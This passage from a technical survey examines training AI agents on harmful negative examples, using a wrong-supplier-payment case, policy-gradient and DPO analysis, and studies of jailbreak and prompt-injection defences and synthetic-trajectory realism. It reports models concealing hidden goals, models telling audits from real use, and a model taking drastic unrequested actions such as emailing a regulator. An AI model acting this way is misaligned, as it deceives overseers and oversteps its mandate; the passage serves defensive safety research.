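A direct penalty on the log-probability of a⁻ pushes in the direction −∇ ln π(a⁻ | h). The reward pushes in the same direction, but its push is multiplied by π(a⁻ | h). This makes it 10,000 times weaker for an action with probability 0.0001, and effectively zero for the 12-token command at −4 nats per token.

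In practice, this factor is the chance that the policy samples the action at all. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safer agents, uses 2,353 tasks, 2,000 of them harmful, and compares the policy's own attempts at each task using group relative policy optimization (GRPO). This training does not directly encourage or discourage an action that never appears in the attempts, however many harmful tasks the set contains.

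A larger penalty doesn't solve this. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt in a group of eight fails, its adjusted score is about −2.6 whether the original penalty was 1 or 1,000. Adding a negative example from another model may not help either. Suppose a weaker model took the harmful action with probability 0.5 and the policy would take it with probability 0.0001. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), another common method, divides the policy's probability by the weaker model's, which gives 0.0002. At typical settings, PPO stops lowering the probability of a penalised action once this ratio falls below 0.8, so the example would have no effect.

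Direct preference optimization (DPO) behaves differently. It trains on pairs of a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, and its push is

β · σ(−m) · [∇ ln π(y⁺) − ∇ ln π(y⁻)]

Here β is a constant, σ is the logistic function, and m is β times the amount, in nats, by which training has widened the log-probability gap between the two responses. At the start m = 0, so σ(−m) is 0.5 for every pair, and an improbable rejected response gets the same initial weight as a likely one. If β = 0.1 and the probability of y⁺ doesn't change, the weight is still 0.12 after the log-probability of y⁻ has fallen by 20 nats. By then the probability of the distant command has dropped from 1.4 in 10²¹ to about 3 in 10³⁰, which makes no one safer. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images and text, likewise finds that DPO often fails to shrink the push enough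 for "easy negatives".

The effect on other actions is more troubling. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, call any such downward push on a response's likelihood a negative gradient. To see what it does, suppose the policy has three options when the wrong name comes back. It looks up the account again with probability 0.9, asks the user with probability 0.0999 and pays with probability 0.0001. The model turns a score zⱼ for each option into a probability, and

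∂ ln π(a⁻) / ∂zⱼ = 1 − πⱼ for the harmful action, and −πⱼ for every other

A penalty with a step size of 1 therefore lowers the score for paying by 0.9999. It raises the score for another lookup by 0.9 and the score for asking by only 0.0999. The third column of the table shows the result.

| Action | Before | After a penalty on paying | After the same penalty plus a reward for asking |
|---|---|---|---|
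| Look up the account again | 0.9 | 0.952 | 0.768 |
| Ask the user | 0.0999 | 0.0475 | 0.232 |
| Pay | 0.0001 | 0.000016 | 0.000031 |

The penalty lowers the payment's probability by less than 0.0001 but raises that of the most likely action, a lookup, by 0.052. Nearly all of that increase comes from asking the user, which becomes half as likely. In this example, the policy only wastes time on extra lookups. If the most likely action were instead the policy's own wording of the payment, suppressing the foreign payment could make that version more common.

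Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. For a simple classifier, they prove that a negative gradient always raises the probability of the most likely remaining option, and they find that the effect tends to be worse when the penalised option was already unlikely. They trained Pythia and Qwen models with DPO on fixed pairs of answers. Over eight epochs (passes through the data), the log-probability of the text made from the model's most likely next tokens rose from −113 to −63, while almost every other kind of response they tracked became less likely, including the preferred answers.

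Their remedy was to train the model to imitate both the preferred and the rejected answers before DPO, which made the rejected answers less improbable. This weakened the squeezing and improved the final model. The method is a poor fit for catastrophic negatives because it would first train the policy to imitate catastrophic actions, such as wiping the database.

A safer remedy is to pair the payment with a good action at the same point, as in the last column of the table. The terms in πⱼ then cancel, so the score for asking rises by 1, the score for paying falls by 1 and the score for another lookup stays the same. The terms cancel exactly only while both actions share a history. Once their first tokens differ, all later tokens have different histories, and safe and unsafe runs from separate tasks may never share one. *Negating Negatives* (Duan, Yi and colleagues, 2024) uses the model's own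 responses as an anchor when there is no preferred response, because training only to make harmful responses less likely can ruin the model.

The table shows a single update, and the pattern may not last. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) checked whether the negative part of each update had pushed models towards the answers they gave once fully trained. When they trained on negatives alone, it consistently did. In DPO, it had no clear effect of this kind on prompts like those used in training. On less familiar prompts, it pushed away from the final answers early in training and towards them later. In PPO and GRPO, it mostly worked against the positive part. These results cast doubt on using squeezing to predict what happens over a whole training run, but they don't show that distant negatives are safe to use, because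 none of the experiments used catastrophic actions.

### Improbable but still relevant

Synthetic examples seem to be of little use when the harmful action is either common or extremely rare. If the policy already takes the action a tenth of the time, the developer can collect real examples. If it would take the action once in 10²¹ attempts, there is almost nothing to correct, and penalizing it may do more harm than good.

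An action can be rare overall but likely in a particular situation. A negative example from such a situation has a large situation distance but a small action distance, so even reward-based training can correct the action. This favours red-teaming, provided that the attack resembles something the policy will encounter.

A policy with a tiny risk in every situation is a harder case because no negative can be close to it, though some are much closer than others. If the chance of harm is 1 in 100,000, every harmful action is at least 11.5 nats away. A negative at 13 nats shows a mistake made much as the policy would make it, while one at 48 nats mostly shows a command the policy would almost never choose. The developer should look for negatives only slightly above the minimum distance and pair each harmful action with a safe one at the same point.

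Negatives can also be too close to good behaviour. Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found that DPO can make preferred responses less likely when the model represents the two responses in a pair too similarly, and that filtering out such pairs helped. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) reports the same side effect in reward-based training, where GRPO's penalties on wrong answers can limit how much more likely correct ones become, or even make them less likely. Deng and colleagues saw this in their search agents, where about 60% of the wrong responses eventually began with a correct search. They attribute the effect to wrong responses that are improbable but resemble correct ones, because an improbable response gets a large update when it is sampled.

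The bad supplier payment fits that description, because the agent correctly reads the invoice and looks up the account before it pays. Penalising the whole trajectory would also discourage the lookup, which reveals the wrong name. The developer can avoid this by penalising only the payment call. Closeness to the policy's own actions may not help every policy equally, however. *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's own responses worked better than fixed ones for Llama-3 but could work worse for Zephyr.

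## Whether negatives closer to the policy train better

The case for preferring close negatives rests on three premises:

- The mistakes a policy will make in use resemble the actions it already finds likely.
- Training on an example changes behaviour mainly in similar cases.
- Close negatives are no worse than distant ones in other respects, such as variety and severity.

If all three hold, a developer with a fixed budget should spend it on close negatives.

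A policy's mistakes resemble its likely actions almost by definition, because the policy has to sample an action to take it. But a developer can collect only the mistakes that occur in a limited number of runs. An agent might pay the wrong supplier once in 100,000 runs but put an invoice in the wrong folder once in 20. The collected mistakes would then be almost all misfiled invoices, which are close to the policy but not catastrophic.

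### The 2024 case for on-policy data

In 2024, Tajwar and colleagues asked when a model learns more from its own fresh responses than from a fixed dataset, and whether training should make bad responses less likely as well as good ones more likely. Their clearest experiments rewarded language models based on response length.

In one version, the reward favoured the shortest possible responses, which the starting model rarely wrote. PPO learned faster when its samples came from a more recent copy of the model. In another version, the reward favoured the average length in the dataset, which the model already tended to write, and using a more recent copy made little difference. In a third, the researchers truncated about 95% of the responses in the preference data, so that the data no longer resembled the model's output. Using a more recent copy then helped even more than in the first version.

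Negative gradients followed the same pattern. DPO, which lowers the probability of rejected responses, beat simply imitating the preferred ones in the first and third versions and roughly matched it in the second. DPO on fresh samples did best where the model rarely gave the ideal response.

A well-behaved agent is more like the average-length case. It already questions a mismatched supplier name in nearly every run, so its most likely action is also the best one, which suggests that on-policy data should add little. However, Tajwar and colleagues measured average reward, which would barely change if catastrophic payments fell from 1 in 100,000 runs to 1 in a million. Their on-policy pairs also replaced both the preferred and the rejected response, so we can't tell whether the closer negatives caused the gains.

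One of their results supports using more distant negatives. DPO made the preferred responses less likely for a small Pythia model, but more likely for a larger Mistral model trained on a different dataset. They think the results differed partly because the second dataset paired responses from models of different ability, which made the good and bad responses easier to tell apart.

### When fixed data works better

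Sun and colleagues tested on-policy data on five models in 2025. They took prompts and responses from an existing dataset, had each model write its own responses to the same prompts, and used one preference model to label both sets. The table shows how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to reference answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, after a correction for length.

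| Model | Before | After fixed data | After its own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Zephyr-7B, already trained on fixed data | 20.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4% | 7.2% | 4.9% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.0% |

Llama-3 gained three times as much from its own responses as from fixed ones, while Zephyr at first gained less than half as much from its own as from fixed ones. After one round of training on fixed data, Zephyr also gained more from its own responses. Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages of training. A model that rarely produces good responses first needs varied examples to learn what the judge prefers. After that, it benefits more from high-quality responses, including its own.

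The explanation was checked by training Zephyr on responses written by Llama-3, which were better than the fixed dataset's responses but less varied. At the start of training, these raised Zephyr's score by 5.4 points, about the same as Zephyr's own responses (5.6) and much less than the fixed dataset (12.7). Variety mattered more at that stage than who had written the responses. After a round of training on the fixed dataset, the Llama-3 responses added 8.6 points, Zephyr's own added 12.5 and the fixed dataset added only 3.0. Data close to the policy therefore had an advantage only later in training.

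A developer can estimate the stage by having the preference model compare the policy's responses with those in the fixed dataset. If it picks the policy's responses more than half the time, on-policy data should work better. It picked Llama-3's responses 62% of the time, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%, which matched the results in the table. The test failed for a Zephyr model that had already been trained on its own responses. That model's responses were picked 58% of the time, but it gained 8.5 points from fixed data and only 5.5 from another round of training on its own responses.

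On-policy data can also make a model much worse. When Llama-3 was trained with another preference method, SLiC-HF, on a round of fixed data and then a round of its own responses, its score fell by about half, to 12.7%.

None of these experiments involved tools or severe harm. But the stage depends on the dataset and the preference model as well as the policy, so one agent could be at different stages for different harms. For example, it might protect passwords well enough to learn from its own occasional leaks, but handle payment fraud so poorly that it needs varied examples from other sources.

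### The model's own mistakes against foreign ones

Chaurasia, Tan and Li make the most direct comparison of close and distant mistakes in a LessWrong post. They trained GPT-4.1 to admit its errors using self-report fine-tuning, which trains a model on short dialogues. In each dialogue, the assistant answers a factual question, and in half of the dialogues the answer is wrong. The user then asks whether the assistant lied, and it confesses if the answer was wrong or stands by it if it was right.

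The researchers used only exam questions that GPT-4.1 answered correctly in 40–80% of ten samples. They compared training data containing wrong answers GPT-4.1 had given with training data containing wrong answers it had never given. Everything else stayed the same, including the questions and dialogue wording. The main versions had 1,188 examples each, and a pair with free-form answers had 976 each.

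| Test | Trained on own mistakes | Trained on foreign mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Confession under pressure to conceal | 5 points | 48 points |
| Disowning a wrong answer the model tends to give | 47% | 27% |
| Rejecting a wrong answer it never gives | 89% | 89% |
| Errors on factual questions that GPT-4.1 had answered correctly | 11% | 48% |

For the first test, the researchers attributed a right or wrong answer to the model and instructed it to argue for the answer and hide any mistake. The score is the confession rate for wrong answers minus the rate for right ones. Training on the model's own mistakes left the score at the untrained model's level. Under a milder instruction to defend the answer, both trained versions confessed reliably, but the untrained model did not.

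The gap was larger on tasks further from the training data. In one task, GPT-4.1 acted as a tutor with a hidden goal, such as getting the student's email address. The version trained on foreign mistakes scored close to the maximum for admitting the goal when asked directly. It was also the only version that reliably revealed the goal when asked open-ended questions.

These results are mixed evidence for using negatives close to the policy. The model trained on its own mistakes was better at disowning such mistakes, as expected if training mainly affects similar cases. But the model trained on mistakes that were not its own was more honest in unfamiliar settings, which matter more to a developer who cannot foresee every harm.

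The training also caused a large rise in factual errors. Chaurasia and colleagues put the untrained model's error rate at essentially zero in their summary and at 9% in their results, so the 11% for own mistakes was a small increase at most. They attribute the 48% to the training method, which teaches the model to give the wrong answers as well as to confess them. A developer training on a bad supplier payment could leave the payment call out of the text the policy imitates and train only on what the policy should have done. That might avoid the extra errors, but it might also lose the benefit, since the researchers say the method doesn't work unless the model learns to give the wrong answers too.

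Another experiment tested whether confessions transferred poorly because the model believed its own mistakes. One training set used wrong answers that GPT-4.1 gave 13% of the time on average (about 2.0 nats from the policy), and another used wrong answers that it gave 65% of the time (about 0.4 nats). The questions in the two sets were similarly difficult. The two models trained on these sets did almost equally well at admitting a hidden goal, and both did much worse than the model trained on foreign mistakes.

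Strength of belief alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the gap, but the groups may overlap. A wrong answer with a probability of 13% has a 25% chance of never appearing in ten samples, so some "foreign" mistakes may have been as likely as the weakly believed ones. By the same standard, nearly every catastrophic action of a well-behaved agent would count as foreign. The experiment compares common mistakes with rarer ones, so it cannot show whether a negative 13 nats from the policy works better than one 48 nats away.

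All the results come from GPT-4.1, mostly with a single random seed. The 43-point gap under pressure to conceal is about three times the largest standard error expected from 100 test questions, so the choice of questions probably doesn't explain it. A second training run could still give a different result. The belief test was smaller and used only one evaluation, and the researchers could not examine the model's internals to learn why foreign mistakes transferred better.

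### Restarting from the policy's own errors

The evidence from safety training is more favourable to close negatives. In *Self-ReSET*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models to recover after they had begun to think through a harmful request. A guard model checks each token of the policy's reasoning. If the reasoning turns unsafe, the method cuts it off at the first unsafe token and stores the opening. Later, the policy starts from that opening and earns a reward if its final answer is safe. New openings replace the oldest ones, so the stored errors come from recent versions of the policy.

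The next table shows the percentage of attacks each model resisted on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests. STAR-1 and SafeChain train a model to imitate safe reasoning from an outside source. DAPO is the same kind of reinforcement learning as Self-ReSET but without stored openings, and RECAP adds a fixed set of unsafe openings.

| Training | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-8B |
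|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.1 | 48.8 | 56.0 |
| SafeChain | 59.6 | 64.0 | 66.8 |
| STAR-1 | 75.0 | 84.0 | 75.0 |
| DAPO | 70.5 | 87.8 | 82.8 |
| RECAP | 74.9 | 93.0 | 80.2 |
| Self-ReSET | 91.3 | 94.6 | 95.1 |

Self-ReSET beat RECAP by about 15 points on two models but by less than 2 on the third. On Qwen3-8B, training with RECAP's fixed openings did slightly worse than training with none. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a stronger model learns less from fixed errors because they differ from the way it actually reasons. This fits the premise that a policy's future mistakes resemble its present ones.

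However, Self-ReSET's openings differed from RECAP's in more than their source. Self-ReSET kept replacing its openings during training and started from a stored one whenever it had any. The two sets may also have covered different harms. Self-ReSET's advantage was also mostly against disguised requests. On HarmBench, where the harmful requests are undisguised, the first model resisted 85% of them after Self-ReSET, 87% after RECAP and 92% after STAR-1.

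Training on the model's own errors also helped with errors planted by others. In the H-CoT attack, an attacker inserts reasoning that gradually makes a harmful request seem acceptable. The two DeepSeek models resisted 23.5% and 37% of these attacks after Self-ReSET, compared with 2% and 10.5% after RECAP. With GPT-4.1, by contrast, training on the model's own mistakes transferred poorly. However, the planted reasoning was partly familiar to the DeepSeek models, because it was designed for DeepSeek-R1, from which both were distilled. The training also differed, since GPT-4.1 imitated written confessions while the reasoning models had to return to a safe answer on their own.

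For an agent, the stored history has to end before the irreversible action, as it does in *Reassembling Distributed Risk*. Its method, ReDiR, runs the base agent through the early turns of a harmful task and keeps the history up to the last request, before the agent responds. The same model then reads a plain statement of the whole task and writes a safe action, usually one that ends the task. A small added component learns to steer the agent towards that action from the original history, while the agent's weights stay frozen.

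The training data came from 55 file-system tasks. On 295 tasks with eight other sets of tools, ReDiR cut the attacks' success rate from 41–63% to 0–7% across three models. MAGE, which uses a separate model to check pending actions, reduced it to 16–34%. ToolShield, which gives the agent written lessons from its own safety tests, reduced it to 26–52%. ReDiR caused no unnecessary refusals on 50 harmless tasks.

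ReDiR did not outperform the other defences against every attack. On AgentDojo, where the attack is in the tool outputs, ReDiR reduced the attack success rate for Qwen3.5-9B from 20.7% to 13.1%, while MAGE reduced it to 1.2%. MAGE also lowered the share of ordinary tasks completed from 83.5% to 69.1%, whereas ReDiR raised it to 88.7%. Neither competing defence trained the same component on another model's histories, so ReDiR's success doesn't show that the agent's own histories were better for training.

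Yin and colleagues had the policy correct its own failed runs. The policy reads the task, the failed run and the reasons for the failure, then proposes several corrected runs. For tasks with a working environment, the method resets the environment and tries each correction. The policy learns from the corrections that are safe and still useful, and never imitates the failed run.

After two rounds, the success rate of AgentDojo attacks on the Qwen model fell from 81% to 54%, and the share of attacked tasks in which the model did what the user wanted rose from 13% to 39%. On AgentHarm, compliance with harmful requests fell from 72% to 12.5%. Refusals of harmless AgentDojo tasks fell slightly, so the model had not simply learned to refuse more. Because the policy itself produced every failure, these results don't show whether another model's failures would have worked as well.

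*RT-Safe* (2026) tested something similar on an agent that moves through a simulated environment in real time. After training on expert demonstrations, the agent produced 120 runs of its own, some successful and some failed. A new copy trained on both the demonstrations and these runs completed more tasks and behaved more safely than one trained on the demonstrations alone. But the new copy also had more data, including the successful runs, so the failures may not have caused the improvement.

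### A safe action in the policy's own words

There is better evidence that the safe action should be close to the policy. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* kept the agent and its training method fixed, changed only the model that wrote the safe actions, and tested each version on 30 harmful tasks.

| Author of the safe actions | Successful attacks out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, the agent's own model | 0 |
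| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 11 |

Actions written by stronger models did not train the agent better. Those from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-27B worked equally well in situations from training, where the agent stopped safely 84% of the time. On new tasks, the rate fell to 67% with DeepSeek's actions and 80% with those of the larger Qwen model, compared with 95% with actions from the agent's own model. ReDiR steers a frozen model, which may make another model's wording especially hard to reproduce, so the gap could be smaller when training changes the policy's weights.

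Two other projects found the same pattern when they did change the weights. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compared refusals written by people with refusals the model had written under a special instruction. The human refusals were improbable under the model, and training on them made it refuse too often and forget earlier skills. Training on its own refusals had neither effect. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, students that learned from text written by a safer teacher could end up less safe than a model that had ordinary safety training.

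Negatives close to the policy can still fail to change its behaviour. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Portuguese-language model, describes three attempts to use DPO to stop the model from complying with harmful requests. All three failed, including one that used pairs the model had generated itself. The report attributes the failures to the model's strong tendency to comply and a small dataset, and warns that DPO can appear to succeed on its training measures without changing behaviour at all.

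For the supplier payment, these results suggest having the policy write its own question to the user about the mismatched name, even if another model generates the bad payment.

### Whether safe behaviour carries over to new tasks

Close negatives come from tasks the policy has already attempted, so their value depends partly on whether what the policy learns from them carries over to other tasks. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) found that safe behaviour carries over across tasks less well than behaviour that ignores safety (*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*).

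A small Llama model was trained to imitate GPT-5.2 on customer-record tasks in a simulated browser. One version of GPT-5.2 followed safety rules, such as telling the user before saving personal information and warning about invalid email addresses, while the other just did the tasks. The table shows how far the Llama model departed from GPT-5.2.

| Teacher | Error on tasks seen in training | Error on new tasks |
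|---|---|---|
| Follows safety rules | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| Ignores safety | 15.8 | 16.9 |

The student learned both kinds of behaviour about equally well on familiar tasks, but on new tasks its error rose by 9.5 points with the safe teacher and 1.2 points with the other teacher. The gap was larger for a neural network that imitated the pilot of a simulated drone. Its errors were all below 1 for familiar destinations. For new destinations, its error was about 25 when the pilot ignored safety, 145 when the pilot avoided forbidden areas and 194 when the pilot allowed for disturbances such as gusts.

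Slutzky and colleagues argue that this is partly a property of safety itself, because a small change in a task can require a large change in how to do it safely. For example, moving a drone's destination slightly might put an obstacle in its path. They prove that, for a simple class of control problems, the safe solution can change much more than the ordinary solution when the task changes, although their bound does not guarantee this difference in every case.

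The students trained only by imitating good behaviour, without negatives, and an error meant a departure from the teacher, not necessarily a harmful action. But if the finding extends to negatives, a developer might gain more by adding new tasks than by finding mistakes closer to the policy on old ones.

In ReDiR, training on file-system tasks protected agents that used quite different tools, which seems to be a counterexample. But the two results may be compatible, because ReDiR's safe action was nearly always to stop, whatever the task, and a safe response that varies less with the task should transfer more easily. Asking about a mismatched supplier name is harder than stopping, because the agent has to notice what is wrong and still help pay the real supplier.

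### The comparison that is still missing

None of these experiments tested a tool-using agent and varied the source of the harmful action while keeping the harm's category, severity and plausibility the same. Chaurasia and colleagues came closest to varying only the source, but they used exam questions. In practice, these properties tend to change along with the source. An agent's own runs mostly contain mild mistakes, while a script can be written to produce severe ones, which may be less believable. So if the agent's own mistakes trained it better, the reason could be their plausibility, and if they trained it worse, it could be their mildness.

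Holding the harm fixed also limits which kind of distance from the policy an experiment can vary. When the wrong supplier name comes back, a developer could test the effect of unfamiliar wording by comparing a payment call worded as the policy would word it with an unusually worded one that sends the same money to the same account. To test the effect of a rarer decision, the developer would have to change the situation so that the policy became more or less likely to pay, while keeping the amount and the victim the same.

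Measuring the result would also be difficult. If one trained policy made the bad payment in 1 of 100,000 runs and another in 1 of 200,000, an experiment would need nearly 5 million runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Researchers could instead estimate the probability each policy gives to a range of harmful actions, or test both policies under attacks that make failure common. But a result under attack might not hold for the rare, unprompted payment that the training was meant to prevent.

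## What judges rate when they call a trajectory realistic

An experiment that holds plausibility constant needs a way to measure it. Most researchers ask people or models whether a trajectory looks realistic, but the word can mean at least four things. Applied to the €18,400 supplier payment, it could mean any of these:

- *The tool calls are valid.* The payment tool exists, and the call gives it an amount and an account number in the right format.
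- *The events are believable.* An invoice could carry the wrong bank details, and a bank's lookup could return another company's name.
- *This agent would act this way.* On seeing the wrong name, the policy would sometimes pay.
- *Such cases occur this often.* Mismatched names make up about the same share of payments in the dataset as in real accounts.

Software can check most of the tool calls. *Judged plausibility* is the rating people or models give when asked whether a trajectory could really have happened, and it mostly concerns the events. Policy distance measures whether this agent would act as the trajectory shows. *Fidelity* is the statistical similarity between a synthetic dataset and a set of real trajectories, and it comes closest to testing frequency.

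A trajectory can have valid calls and unbelievable events. In two of ATBench's published examples, a tool's reply carries the attack in a field named "_injected_instruction". The format is fine, but no attacker would label an attack that way, and a policy trained on such replies might learn to distrust only the label. (The examples are condensed, so the full trajectories may differ.)

The events can be believable when the action is foreign to the policy, as with a careless small model's payment to the wrong account.

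An action can also be typical of the policy in a situation that rarely arises. Suppose the policy usually pays when the bank's lookup is down and returns a blank name. If blank names come up in 1 out of 10,000 real payments but in a tenth of the dataset's payments, the dataset greatly overstates how often they occur. A dataset with the right share of blank names could still be unrealistic if its trajectories include calls to a payment tool that doesn't exist.

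Developers often include too many catastrophes on purpose, since a training set with realistic frequencies would contain almost none. The drawback is false alarms. Suppose 1 payment in 10,000 is bad, and the trained policy wrongly stops 1% of the good ones, perhaps because the bank abbreviates suppliers' names. It will then ask roughly 100 needless questions for every bad payment it catches.

### ATBench's 4.09 out of 5

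Li and colleagues asked three computer-science graduate students with research backgrounds in agent safety to each rate the realism of 50 ATBench trajectories from 1 to 5. A 1 meant clearly unrealistic, 3 uncertain or mixed, and 5 realistic.

| Aspect | Student 1 | Student 2 | Student 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | 4.08 | 4.04 | 3.94 | 4.02 |
| Tool definitions | 4.44 | 3.90 | 4.10 | 4.15 |
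| Tool replies | 3.94 | 4.14 | 4.30 | 4.13 |
| Plausibility of the attack or risk | 3.86 | 4.06 | 4.30 | 4.07 |
| Overall | 4.06 | 4.04 | 4.16 | 4.09 |

Li and colleagues suggest that user requests scored lowest because model-written users tend to put all the background and constraints into one message. Real users may write less or spread the details over several messages. One ATBench request, for example, gives an access token, a project number and a wallet number in a single sentence. Li and colleagues attribute the high score for tool definitions to the tools themselves, most of which came from public services and earlier research.

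The ratings barely support either explanation, though both are sensible. The average ratings of the highest and lowest aspects differ by only 0.13, while the students differed by as much as 0.54 on a single aspect. Only one student rated tool definitions highest, and only one rated user requests lowest.

The average also doesn't show how many trajectories were bad. A mean of 4.09 could come from a set in which nearly everything scored 4, or from one in which 77% scored 5 and 23% scored 1. In a training set of 10,000, the second pattern would mean about 2,300 clearly unrealistic examples. The study does not separate safe trajectories from unsafe ones, so it gives no score for the negatives alone.

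A more serious gap is that the agent's own decision isn't one of the four aspects. The students may have considered it when rating the plausibility of the risk or giving the overall score. But a policy trained on the bad payment learns from the decision to pay, and the study doesn't show whether that decision seemed realistic for an agent.

The students also rated no real trajectories for comparison. ATBench's 4.09 would be a strong result if they had given real runs 4.1, but it would show a clear gap if they had given them 4.8. Mixing in a few dozen real runs in the same format, without telling the students, would have provided this comparison.

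The choice of raters could have raised or lowered the scores. People who study agent safety have probably read many synthetic trajectories, so they might notice artificial details quickly, or be so used to them that they no longer notice. An accountant would be a better judge of whether a supplier's bank details go wrong in this way.

The scale doesn't measure how often a trajectory would occur, so a rater could reasonably give a 5 to something that happens once a decade. Li and colleagues warn against treating the distribution of their trajectories as the same as that of deployed agents.

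ToolEmu (2023) used GPT-4 to imitate tools, including ones for banking, health records, door locks and traffic control, and to look for failures in how agents used them. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), which uses the same test, describes its user requests as harmless but underspecified. Human validators answered a blunter question, whether the failures ToolEmu identified were real-world risks, and confirmed 68.8% of them, according to Li, Fung and colleagues.

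If a developer had trained on every failure ToolEmu reported, nearly a third of the examples would therefore have been false alarms. That figure is now mostly of historical interest, because current models can probably imitate tools better than GPT-4 did. It also can't be converted to ATBench's scale, because it comes from yes-or-no verdicts on failures, and a trajectory can look realistic without containing a real risk.

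### Comparing synthetic data with real data

Simulated tools are the easiest part of a trajectory to compare with their real counterparts. *MCP-Persona* (2026) tested 14 simulated tools for Lark, a workplace app, against 50 recorded interactions with the real service, half successful and half failed. For each recording, the researchers loaded the simulator with a reconstruction of the service's state just before the call, then compared its reply with the real one. On two measures of textual similarity, the simulator's replies were about three times as close to the real ones as those of a simpler simulator, which tended to return generic error messages instead of the service's own error codes.

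A developer could check the simulated bank lookup in the same way. The recordings could all come from ordinary payments, so nobody would have to lose money.

Whole trajectories are harder. SynAE, the framework behind the diversity experiments described earlier, includes two fidelity measures based on embeddings:

KNN-precision = share of synthetic examples that lie close to a real one

KNN-recall = share of real examples that lie close to a synthetic one

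The cutoff for "close" is the distance from an example to its k-th nearest neighbour within its own dataset. Low precision means the synthetic data contains examples unlike any real ones, while low recall means it misses some kinds of real examples. A synthetic dataset made up of copies of one real conversation would have high precision and low recall.

Wang and colleagues also compare how often each tool appears. Their tool usage match is the total variation distance between the two sets of frequencies. A related measure compares which tool follows a given call.

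These measures work poorly when there are few or no real catastrophes to compare with. Recall for catastrophes is undefined with no real cases, because it is 0 divided by 0, and with one real case it can only be 0% or 100%. The developer could compare the negatives with real harmless runs instead, but the result would depend heavily on which runs they chose.

Suppose that in every negative the agent reads the invoice, looks up the account and pays. If the real runs are ordinary payments with matching names, they use the same three tools equally often, and the tool usage distance is 0. If the names differed in the real runs and the agent asked the user instead of paying, the tool usage distance is 1/3, and the distance between the distributions of the next tool after the lookup is 1, the largest possible value. The same negatives therefore score perfectly against the first set of runs and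 poorly against the second, where the score is lower because of the payment that makes them negatives.

Precision has a similar problem. One harmful call barely changes a trajectory's embedding, so high precision might show only that the rest of the trajectory looks normal.

SynAE's check for valid data needs no real examples, but it has to be changed before it can be used here. By default, a model judges whether the tool calls accomplish the user's request. A trajectory in which the agent pays the wrong account would therefore count as invalid data, even if it is a good negative example. The developer has to check the format of the tool calls separately from whether they did what the user wanted.

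### Asking a model which one is real

A *discriminator* is a model that classifies examples as real or synthetic. If it does no better than chance, the synthetic examples are realistic enough that this particular model can't distinguish them from real ones.

*Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) used a discriminator to improve training data for guard models at JPMorgan Chase. A generator model wrote harmful queries for a financial chatbot or search engine. The discriminator compared a real query with a synthetic one, picked the real one and explained its choice. A third model used the explanations to rewrite the generator's instructions, so that the next batch had fewer of the features the discriminator had used to identify synthetic queries.

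But every real query was harmless and every synthetic one was harmful, so the discriminator could tell them apart just by spotting harm. The original instructions limited it to language patterns, coherence and similar features. When Lakara and colleagues let an optimiser revise those instructions as well, the focus shifted to harm after one round. The new instructions described the discriminator as a content safety expert and included the principle that "Real data is safe, benign". Lakara and colleagues therefore kept the discriminator's instructions fixed.

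Catastrophic negatives would allow the same shortcut. Comparing only the steps before the harm, as suggested earlier for classifiers, avoids this shortcut but does not test the decision to pay.

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, ran a similar comparison using Petri, a red-teaming tool in which one model invents a scenario, plays the user and the tools, and tries to get a target model to misbehave. A copy of the target saw an audit transcript beside a real one and ranked them by realism. If the two were indistinguishable, it would rank the audit as more realistic half the time.

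| Target model | Ordinary audits that won | Refined audits that won |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

For the refined audits, the auditor drafted four versions of each action. A copy of the target criticised them, the auditor revised each version, and the copy chose the one that looked most like real use. This helped with every target, but judges still picked the real transcript as more realistic at least 74% of the time.

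The figures for different targets aren't comparable, because each model judged its own audits. Opus 4.8's audits may have been less realistic than Sonnet 4.6's, or Opus may have been better at recognizing audits. The real transcripts came from WildChat, a collection of ordinary conversations with a chatbot, so the models may have recognized some audits by their subject matter, as happened with harm in Fence.

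Accurate tools narrowed the gap only slightly. In a separate test on coding tasks, Ahlqvist and colleagues gave the target the system prompt and tool definitions of a real coding agent. The audits' win rate rose from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 but reached no more than 3% for the other four models. This is further evidence that valid tool calls don't make events believable.

The refined audits were more realistic, but they followed their assigned scenarios less closely. Win rates also rose among those that stayed on target. GPT-5.5 took fewer drastic, unrequested actions, such as emailing a regulator, because the refined audits no longer contained the blunt pressure that had provoked them. When the researchers used a similar amount of computing on longer audits instead, they found more worrying behaviour, but in less realistic transcripts. A red team that wants severe negatives may therefore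 have to accept less realism.

These results don't contradict ATBench's 4.09, since raters in the two studies judged different material. But they show why a high rating alone is weak evidence of realism, because people may find a trajectory believable on its own and still pick it out as the fake when they see it beside a real one.

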